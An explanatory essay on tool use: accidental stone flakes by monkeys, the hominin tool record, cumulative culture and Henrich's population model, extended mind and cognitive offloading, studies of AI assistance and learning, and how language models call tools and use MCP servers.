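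Cracking nuts with stones is more common among monkeys than pounding stones together, and in 2023 Tomos Proffitt's team showed that it can also produce stone flakes. The team collected 1,119 stone pieces from 40 places on an island in Thailand where long-tailed macaques crack oil palm nuts, according to Popular Archaeology. Just over 200 of the pieces were whole or broken flakes, according to Archaeology Magazine's *When Did Hominins Begin to Produce Tools?* (2023). The flakes had come off when a macaque missed the nut or broke its hammer.

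Science News' *Some monkeys accidentally make stone flakes that resemble ancient hominid tools* reports that the monkeys' flakes could easily pass for ones from 17 East African sites between 3.3 and 1.56 million years old. Gizmodo reports the researchers' estimate that monkey flakes could replace 20 to 30% of the flakes in an early hominin collection before the difference became statistically detectable. This resemblance does not mean that monkeys or accidents produced any particular ancient collection. In Smithsonian Magazine, the palaeoanthropologist Jason Lewis calls that "a hypothesis that needs to be tested".

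Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, added another species, the yellow-breasted capuchin. At Fazenda Matos, a farm in Brazil, these monkeys stand upright, lift a stone to head height with both hands and slam it down on a nut. The researchers collected every stone piece within a square metre around each of 11 anvils, for a total of 357 pieces. Only 24 were hammers or hammer fragments, but these made up 86% of the weight. The flaked hammers had about nine scars each on average, often side by side or overlapping, as on a core that a person has worked.

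One large flake from the site had marks on both faces from use as a hammer, and a row of three small chips had come off one edge. If it had been found at an ancient site, archaeologists might have classed it as a retouched tool, a flake whose edge somebody had deliberately reworked. Nobody saw how the chips came off, but accidental damage during pounding is the simplest explanation.

Many archaeologists suspect that hominin toolmaking began with accidents like these. A hominin that cracked nuts or bones with stones would have left sharp flakes around the anvil. The new steps would have been to cut something with a flake, and then to strike a stone in order to get another. The Serra da Capivara capuchins do not cut with their flakes, perhaps because nothing they eat needs cutting.

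### What archaeologists now require as evidence of intent

Since single flakes can mislead, archaeologists need to compare whole collections. Proffitt's 2025 study found these differences between the stones from monkeys' nut cracking and the Oldowan, the earliest widespread hominin stone technology:

| Feature | Monkeys' nut-cracking sites | Oldowan sites |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of the stone with flake scars | Usually one | Often two or more |
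| Exterior platform angle | Larger and more variable | Smaller and more consistent |
| Backs of the flakes | More often covered entirely in the stone's weathered outer skin | More often scarred by earlier flakes |
| Pounding damage on the flaked stones | Extensive | Lacking on core platforms at some early sites |
| Choice of stone | At Fazenda Matos, hammers match the size and shape of local stones | After 2 million years ago, fine-grained stone for flakes and harder igneous stone for hammers |

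Heavy pounding damage in a collection makes it more likely that the flakes were a by-product. In that case, Proffitt and colleagues want evidence of intent beyond the flakes and cores, such as cut marks on nearby bones or signs that somebody selected good flaking stone or brought it from elsewhere.

Flake size is a poor guide to toolmaking skill. In a statistical comparison of several features at once, the stones from Fazenda Matos fell within the range of early hand-axe sites, although capuchins make nothing like a hand-axe. Capuchins break off big flakes because they use big stones and hit them hard.

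### The hominin record

Lomekwi 3, in Kenya, is the oldest proposed toolmaking site. Sonia Harmand and colleagues reported large cores and flakes from there in 2015 and dated them to 3.3 million years ago. If they are right, toolmaking began before the earliest known members of our genus, *Homo*. In 2019 Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo and Luis Alcalá questioned the evidence, and in 2020 Will Archer and colleagues disputed whether the pieces were in their original position in the ancient sediment. If the pieces had moved there from a younger layer, the date would not apply to them.

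The monkey studies give another reason for caution about the Lomekwi stones, which have both pounding damage and flake scars. However, the stones differed from the monkeys' nut-cracking debris in Proffitt's statistical comparison, so they can't be explained simply as the same kind of debris. Some researchers interpret marks on bones from Dikika, Ethiopia, about 3.4 million years old, as cuts from butchery, while others think the marks have a natural cause.

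The Oldowan lasted from about 2.9 to 1.6 million years ago. Its toolmakers struck small, sharp flakes from small stone cores, and these cut hide and meat better than teeth and fingers could. Archaeologists have found early Oldowan tools with remains of both *Homo habilis* and *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative, so more than one kind of hominin may have made them. In 2025 David Braun and colleagues described Oldowan tools from three layers at Namorotukunan, Kenya, between 2.75 and 2.44 million years old. The method changed little in those 300,000 years, although the local climate changed a lot.

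Oldowan toolmakers also carried stone. In 2025 Emma Finestone and colleagues traced tools at least 2.6 million years old from Nyayanga, Kenya, to sources up to 13 km away. Someone who carries good stone that far probably expects to need it, much as the Goualougo chimpanzees seem to when they bring fishing probes to a termite nest. But toolmakers could also have moved the stone in several short trips, with no one planning the whole journey.

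It is unclear whether hominins invented flaking once or many times. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. This fits a single tradition, but frequent reinvention could also produce a record without long gaps. The skill is probably older than the oldest known site. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the spacing of known Oldowan sites that the technology began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Including Lomekwi pushes the estimate for flaking back to 3.89 million years ago. Hominins may have used naturally sharp stones or broken bone even before that.

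Hand-axes are the best-known tools of the Acheulean, which lasted from about 1.7 million to 300,000 years ago and which archaeologists usually attribute to *Homo erectus* and its close relatives. Oldowan knappers mostly wanted the flakes, whereas hand-axe makers removed flakes to shape the piece that remained, often into a teardrop with a sharp edge around it. Each removal had to serve the final form and leave good striking platforms for later ones, so the maker had to keep a target form in mind for much longer than an Oldowan knapper did.

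Hominins sometimes flaked bone much as they flaked stone. In 2025 Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 tools from Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania, that hominins made about 1.5 million years ago from the thick limb bones of elephants, hippos and other large animals. In January 2026 Simon Parfitt and Silvia Bello reported a 480,000-year-old elephant-bone hammer from Boxgrove, England, that its owner had used to finish or resharpen flint tools.

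Wood survives only in unusual conditions, often in waterlogged ground, so the first wooden tools are probably much older than the oldest finds. At Kalambo Falls, Zambia, Larry Barham and colleagues found two logs, at least 476,000 years old, that fitted together at a deliberately cut notch. A digging stick from Marathousa 1 in Greece, which Annemieke Milks and colleagues described in 2026, is about 430,000 years old. The 35 wooden tools reported in 2025 from Gantangqing, China, are about 300,000 years old. The spears from Schöningen, Germany, were thought to be of similar age until a 2025 study dated them to about 200,000 years ago.

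The next addition was hafting, which means fixing a stone part to a handle or shaft. Stone points from Kathu Pan in South Africa, about 500,000 years old, have damage that Jayne Wilkins and colleagues attributed to use as spear tips, though other researchers dispute this. Flakes from Campitello in Italy carry birch tar from about 200,000 years ago. The crows that made compound tools only had to push the pieces together, but someone who glues a point to a shaft has to prepare two parts and an adhesive, such as birch tar, which is made by heating bark. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people would find hafting extremely hard to learn just by watching.

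### Cumulative culture and when it began

Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements over generations until a design exceeds what one individual would invent alone. Researchers compare it to a ratchet because each generation starts from the last one's gains. According to *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, new designs can come from chaining existing elements together, recombining them or putting them to a new use. Learners do not need to be inventive for improvements to build up. For example, most young children can make a hook after a single demonstration, even though they can't invent one.

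Stone toolmaking may have existed for a long time without this build-up. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individual hominins could have worked out early techniques on their own. This applies the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which Bandini and Tennie favour for animals, to our own ancestors. If so, similar tools could have kept appearing for hundreds of thousands of years because each generation reinvented them, perhaps after seeing that others had sharp flakes.

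Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when toolmaking became too complex for individuals to invent on their own. They divided each toolmaking method into procedural units, or distinct manufacturing steps, such as grinding the edge of a platform before striking it. According to ScienceAlert, they counted the steps in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

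They also needed to know how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. As ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) explains, they used three comparisons: tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools that inexperienced people made in experiments, and random flaking. These took between one and six steps. The ancient sequences compare as follows:

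| Period | Steps in a sequence | Compared with the baseline of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After about 600,000 years ago | Up to 18 | Far exceeds it |

Paige and Perreault therefore place the start of cumulative culture at about 600,000 years ago. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans may have separated after that, in which case both could have inherited the capacity for cumulative culture.

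The jump from seven steps to 18 is large, but the count can only show when cumulative culture had clearly changed stone tools. Earlier hominins could have passed on improvements that added no steps, such as a better choice of stone, or improvements to wooden tools that have since rotted. The baseline is also uncertain. Modern volunteers who have never knapped stone have still seen knives and axes, which might make the baseline too high. But they have had much less practice than hominins who handled stone every day, which might make it too low.

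Other evidence points to roughly the same period. The notched logs, possible spear tips and more regular use of fire all date from the last 800,000 years. At Jaljulia in Israel, knappers reused the idea of the hand-axe by striking a single large flake of a planned shape from its surface. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats this as cumulative culture, because the new method depends on the old one.

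### Chimpanzee tool sets

A few researchers think chimpanzees have a modest form of cumulative culture. Archaeologists have found chimpanzee nut-cracking sites more than 4,000 years old, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, but most chimpanzee tools are made from plants and leave no such record. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues used genes instead in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024). Female chimpanzees usually move to another community when they mature, so genetic links between communities show where females could have carried techniques.

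Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* describes a study of 240 chimpanzees from 35 communities and all four subspecies. The researchers reconstructed about 5,000 years of ancestry from shared stretches of DNA, which get shorter over the generations. They used rare genetic variants to trace older links, back to about 15,000 years. They then compared these links with the distribution of 15 foraging behaviours, which required no tool, one tool or a tool set.

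Chimpanzee communities that shared tool sets tended to have past migration links. Behaviours without tools showed no such pattern. This is what one would expect if chimpanzees can easily reinvent simple techniques but mostly learn complicated ones from others. The researchers also found past migration links between places with a full tool set and places with a simpler version of it, usually just one of its parts. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* takes this to mean that chimpanzees built the complex versions by adding to or modifying the simple ones.

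The anthropologist Thomas Morgan, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. But the evidence is indirect. Communities with recent common ancestors often live in similar forests with similar prey, and a tool set for underground termite nests is useless without such nests. Researchers also cannot tell from the genetic links which version came first, since a community could have had the full tool set and lost part of it. And a few captive chimpanzees have used two tools in turn with no known experience of doing so.

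Even if the researchers are right, chimpanzees' longest chains of improvement seem to be very short. To get honey, chimpanzees use a set of tools to pound open a hive, break into its inner chamber and swab out the honey. Andrea Migliano, one of the senior researchers, attributes the limit to chimpanzees' strict hierarchies, rare movement between groups and lack of spoken language. Her team thinks hominins began to move between groups more and eventually came to depend on what they learned from each other.

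### Henrich's model of skill and population

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had already modeled mathematically how the number of connected learners could affect technology. He imagines a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most copies are worse than the original. But people make different mistakes and try different things, so occasionally a learner ends up better than the expert. The next generation then copies that learner.

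The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

*change* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

- *α* is the loss in copying, measured as how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill.
- *β* is the spread of copying errors. A large *β* means that learners' results differ a lot, so more of them surpass the expert.
- *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm.
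- 0.577 is Euler's constant. It appears because Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average of this curve lies 0.577*β* above its peak.

In the equation, the best person in a group of *N* people whose skills follow this curve is expected to be *β* ln *N* above the average. People who copy the best person end up, on average, *α* − 0.577*β* below that person. Average skill rises if the best person's lead is larger than this loss.

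Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill from declining, *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α*/*β* = 7, this is e^6.423, or about 616. Skill grows only when *N* exceeds that number. If *α*/*β* = 8, the group needs about 1,674 people. The table shows the change per generation for both cases, with *β* set to 1:

| Number of learners | Easier skill (*α* = 7) | Harder skill (*α* = 8) |
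|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 400 | −0.43 | −1.43 |

When the group shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 people, the easier skill keeps improving but the harder one starts to decline. A small group can therefore lose its hardest techniques while its simpler ones improve, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools and other equipment, while people on the mainland had most of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Meanwhile, some stone tools became smaller and finer. Henrich estimated that about 800 people on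 the island would have been learning any one craft, which is enough for the easier skill in the table but not for the harder one.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians had less use for the missing equipment. Henrich replied by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and good canoes. This makes a purely environmental explanation less likely, but Tasmania's isolation is only one of many differences between the two places.

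### The archaeological challenge and the reply

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and its application to Tasmania. They pointed out that people in small societies learn many skills mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person available. If everyone copies only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, larger groups do not gain skill as they do in the model. People can also make up for a lack of experts by practising more.

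Their archaeological objection is more damaging. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which seem harder to make, but the model predicts that difficult skills would be lost first. Even the loss of fishing, which Henrich had treated as the most striking case, is uncertain, because the early fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

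Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex technology, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found the predicted link with population size. Mark Collard, the second author of this critique, has himself found such a link. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more varied and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, such as full-time blacksmiths, who can master techniques that part-time ones cannot.

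Henrich and eight other researchers answered in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually combine ways of learning. They start with their parents and then copy somebody more successful. Henrich's original paper covers this case. If people copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

*change* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)]

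Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays at 616 for any *p* above zero. This answers the objection that the model works only if everyone copies the best person. However, the equation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they learn from a parent. If children copy their parents imperfectly too, skills need more favourable conditions to grow.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues also dispute the negative tests, because those tests counted the people in each group. The *N* in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, and people in a small band may learn from many neighbouring bands. This is a fair criticism, but it makes the theory harder to test against the past, because nobody recorded who learned from whom. Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom, and Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected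 groups accumulated more skill on new tasks, and some in which small groups lost skill.

They left Tasmania for a separate paper, arguing that the theory does not depend on it. The experiments support this because they show, independently of Tasmania, that group size can affect skill. But Vaesen and colleagues' argument about bone points still counts against Henrich's explanation of Tasmania, because a shortage of experts should not make people lose an easy technique while they keep harder ones.

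## Tools that carry part of the thinking

Hand-axes and bone points act on hide, wood and flesh. People also make tools that do part of their remembering, perceiving or calculating. A herder who cuts one notch in a stick for each sheep can check the flock in the evening by matching sheep to notches, even without knowing how to count. A map lets a traveller compare two routes without walking either, and a telescope shows things too faint to see with the naked eye. A gorilla that tests the depth of water with a stick also gets information from a tool, but the stick keeps no record of the result.

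### What paper does in a multiplication

In a written number, a digit's value depends on its position, so the 8 in 86 means 80. This lets a person multiply large numbers while knowing only the products of single digits. To multiply 347 by 86 on paper:

1. Multiply 347 by 6. Since 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 = 24, plus 4 makes 28, so write 8 and carry 2. Finally, 3 × 6 = 18, plus 2 makes 20. The first row is 2,082.
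2. Multiply 347 by 8 in the same way to get 2,776. The 8 stands for 80, so write this one place to the left, as 27,760.
3. Add the two rows to get 29,842.

A person can follow the same steps without paper, but has much more to remember:

| Part of the job | In the head | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping 347 and 86 available | Memory | The page |
| Finding products such as 7 × 6 | Memory | Memory |
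| Keeping each carried digit | Memory | A small written digit |
| Keeping 2,082 while working out 27,760 | Memory | The first row |
| Adding hundreds to hundreds | Attention to each digit's place | The columns |

Paper therefore stores the numbers, while the person still finds the products. A calculator does both, so its user only has to enter the right numbers and notice an absurd answer, for example by comparing it with a rough estimate such as 350 × 90 = 31,500. A computer can carry out millions of such steps without anyone seeing the intermediate results.

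### Actions that make thinking easier

People also rearrange ordinary objects to help themselves think, as when someone sorts nuts and bolts before assembling a machine. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call this an epistemic action, a physical action whose main purpose is to make a mental task faster, easier or more reliable. They distinguish it from a pragmatic action, which brings a person physically closer to the goal.

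They studied the difference in Tetris, a video game in which shapes made of four squares fall down the screen and the player turns and shifts them to fill rows. If players decided where a piece should go before turning it, a piece with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often, an average of 1.5. Players turned the pieces more than this, and often started turning them before they could have finished deciding.

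Some of the early turns revealed information. Pieces entered from the top of the screen a row at a time, and turning one exposed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this most when the visible part could have belonged to several pieces. Other turns probably saved mental effort. A player could turn a piece on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the turn took 800 to 1,200. Their estimate is rough because it comes from how long three players took to judge whether two pieces matched, which involves more than imagining a turn.

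*Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, by Maglio and Kirsh, later reported that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve. *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, by Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), challenged this with 173 games by 59 players, many much more skilled than the earlier players. It tried five ways of identifying epistemic actions, and the best players made few by any of them. On the loosest measure, the actions became more common among improving beginners and then rarer among experts. This makes sense if practice speeds up mental rotation until pressing the key no longer saves time. However, epistemic actions are hard to count from a record of moves, because a player who moves a piece back may have changed their mind.

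### When people choose a reminder

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work a task demands, such as writing a shopping list or setting an alarm. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies suggesting that 50 to 70% of everyday memory failures involve forgetting to do something one had intended. Reminders prevent many of these failures but take time to set up, so people have to decide when they are worth it.

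Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how well people make this decision. Participants dragged 15 numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on a screen. Five of the circles briefly appeared in a colour that meant they should go to a different side instead. A participant could remember this or immediately move the circle next to the correct side as a reminder. A correct response earned 10 points from memory but only 2 to 9 with a reminder, depending on the trial. The computer sometimes overrode the participant's choice, so the researchers could measure everyone's accuracy with and without reminders.

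In the group without training, participants were right 65.1% of the time from memory and 97.0% with reminders. The two methods therefore earned the same when a reminder was worth

10 × 65.1 / 97.0 = 6.7 points.

But participants began to prefer reminders at about 5.1 points. When a reminder was worth 6 points, they preferred reminders even though they could expect 5.8 points per circle with them and 6.5 from memory.

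Participants underestimated their memory, predicting before the task that they would get only 47% right. A second group predicted their score before each of five practice trials and then learned how they had done. In this group, the gap between the break-even value and the value at which people switched was 0.8 points instead of 1.6. Misjudging their memory therefore seems to explain part of the overuse. Gilbert and colleagues add in a review that people also use reminders to avoid effort. Someone who knowingly gives up a few points for an easier task isn't necessarily making a mistake.

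### Whether a notebook can be part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some external aids to memory are part of the mind. Their main example compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too.

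Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head.

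They did not mean that every book a person owns is part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets these conditions:

- He nearly always has it with him and consults it whenever it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past.

Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the last condition was necessary. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates their claim that external devices such as a calculator can be part of a person's thinking process from their claim that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the brain. She considers the claim about beliefs more contentious.

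Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that the argument rests on a confusion between being connected to a mind and being part of one. A mathematician may depend on a pencil to do a sum, but that doesn't make the pencil a thinker. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on a language, while thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that the question is whether the pencil or neuron belongs to a larger system that does. He added that a person can reason with an imagined Venn diagram, whose circles also depend on convention, and that nobody doubts this reasoning is mental. Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010) includes both the objection and Clark's reply.

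The disagreement is about how closely an external part must resemble an internal one. Otto has to read his notebook, and human memory has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the end of a list than for the middle. Clark thinks it is enough that the information guides action in a similar way, but Adams and Aizawa disagree.

The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a weaker view, that thinking depends heavily on tools but takes place in the person. This view explains everything Otto does, including how lost he would be without his notebook, and doesn't require a new idea of where the mind ends. The experiments described here can't show that Clark and Chalmers are wrong, but the results can all be explained without their stronger claim.

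These two views lead to different readings of a test that takes an aid away. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, testing him without it is like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off. On the weaker view, the test shows what Otto himself can remember. An AI chatbot rarely meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because its answer to a new question is not something the user accepted earlier, and trusting it automatically may be unwise.

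### Learning with an AI system

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested what students could do with an AI aid and then without it. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers.

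The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the students without AI gives these results:

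| Aid during practice | Practice score | Exam score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores much more and had no clear effect on exam scores.

Students most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it this, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems where GPT Base had made more logical errors in practice. The researchers therefore think the main problem was that students copied answers instead of working them out. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its accuracy and its use of hints, so comparing the two can't fully separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of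 copying. Students who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed the problem of wrong answers by giving an assistant based on GPT-5 the correct solution to every question. In the best-controlled of their three trials, with 585 people in the analysis, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without the assistant and then three more without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar trial on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, respectively.

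The way people used the assistant for fractions seemed to matter:

| Reported use of the assistant | People | Last three problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table does not prove that asking for answers caused the low scores. But the groups had performed similarly on a pretest, so a difference in initial skill is a less likely explanation. The session took only about 15 minutes, nobody lost money for wrong answers, and the assistant disappeared without warning. Some participants may have become less willing to make an effort without losing the ability to work with fractions. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

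Adults learning a professional skill can have similar trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the other group averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The groups' scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

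Four developers who simply had the AI write their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write their code and then asked questions to understand the code averaged 86%. These groups are too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that getting code from an AI does not have to prevent learning.

### Better work without the same skill

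In a job, the quality of the work may matter more than what the worker learns. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose and solve in a reply to their boss. An assistant based on GPT-4.1 raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary) for people with less education and by 0.83 for people with more. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.55 to 0.14.

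Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated ones did slightly better. This shows they had learned something about the problem, but not that they could solve a new one. Heavy users of the assistant did much better on these questions if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

Cruces and colleagues also review other studies of AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained at least 30%, while the most experienced gained little. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI business advice, however, the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

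Good results with an aid can give a misleading impression of what someone can do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game scored by the number of discs they held. When they played without help, they averaged only 0.25 discs more than people who had never had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they rated their own success higher than those people did.

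### When an aid adds to ability and when it replaces practice

Whether an aid interferes with learning depends on which steps it takes over. A pupil who multiplies on paper still practises the times tables, while one who uses a calculator doesn't. The calculator does no harm if the lesson is about planning a budget, because the pupil still has to decide what to add and multiply. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI could do what the developers were supposed to be learning to do.

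An aid can also improve learning by supplying something the learner lacks. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to study mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned more than those given no help, and about as much as those given human tutors' hints.

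Making help less convenient may encourage people to try for themselves first. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked an AI for help more often when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who worked more independently improved more. This may be partly because weaker players needed more help to begin with, although the researchers tried to account for that by estimating each person's initial ability.

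It is less clear whether AI erodes skills that people already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After experienced doctors began routinely using AI to find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations without AI, down from 28.4%. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period.

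Aviation has a longer record of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills. But they got worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, the skills a pilot needs most when the automation fails.

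## AI systems that use and make tools

An AI assistant may use a calculator to do a pupil's sum. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which produce only text. A language model can't look up today's exchange rate or send an email by itself, so developers connect it to programs that can, which they call tools. An AI agent, a system that pursues a given goal over many steps by choosing and taking its own actions, depends on these tools for almost everything it does. Some agents also write tools they lack, and some robots use implements that software designed for them.

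### How a language model calls a tool

Suppose a user asks a model with a currency tool and a calculator what 86 hotel rooms at €347 each cost in dollars. The exchange rate in this example is invented.

1. The software around the model gives it a short text description of each tool. The description of the currency tool gives its name, `exchange_rate`, what it does, and the two inputs it needs, `from` and `to`.
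2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer: `exchange_rate(from="EUR", to="USD")`.
3. The surrounding software recognises the request and runs the currency program.
4. The program returns 1.10, and the software adds this number to the text that the model receives next.
5. The model writes a second request, `calculator("347 * 86 * 1.10")`. The result is 32,826.2, so the model tells the user that the rooms cost $32,826.20.

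The calculator doesn't prevent errors in the model's requests. If the model swapped the two currencies, it would get a rate of about 0.91 and a believable total of about $27,000.

Toolformer, a 2023 system by Timo Schick and colleagues, showed that a language model can learn when to call a calculator, search engine or calendar, and what to put in the request. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should now design software for agents as well as people. A person can guess what an unclear button does, but an agent needs explicit inputs, outputs and error messages.

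The word "tool" means something different here than in biology. A software tool is a function that another program runs on request. The model never holds or moves it, so it would not qualify under the 2011 definition, and the rifle raised the same difficulty. The wider definition, which also covers getting information, fits better if a program can count as an object. A tool that sends email changes something outside the model, and a currency tool gets information, as the gorilla's stick did in the water. Somebody designed each supplied tool for its purpose, though, so these tools are more like hammers in a toolbox than sticks found on a forest floor.

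### What 177,000 published tools do

Many developers publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. They package one or more tools in a program called an MCP server, which any compatible agent can use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery for these servers and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, unpopular projects and anything that was not a working description of a server with tools, Stein was left with 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

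A language model then sorted the tools into three types. To check its sorting, fourteen human experts each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type | What the tool does | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data | Searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or ideas | Checking a website for accessibility | 13.4% | 3.3% |
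| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

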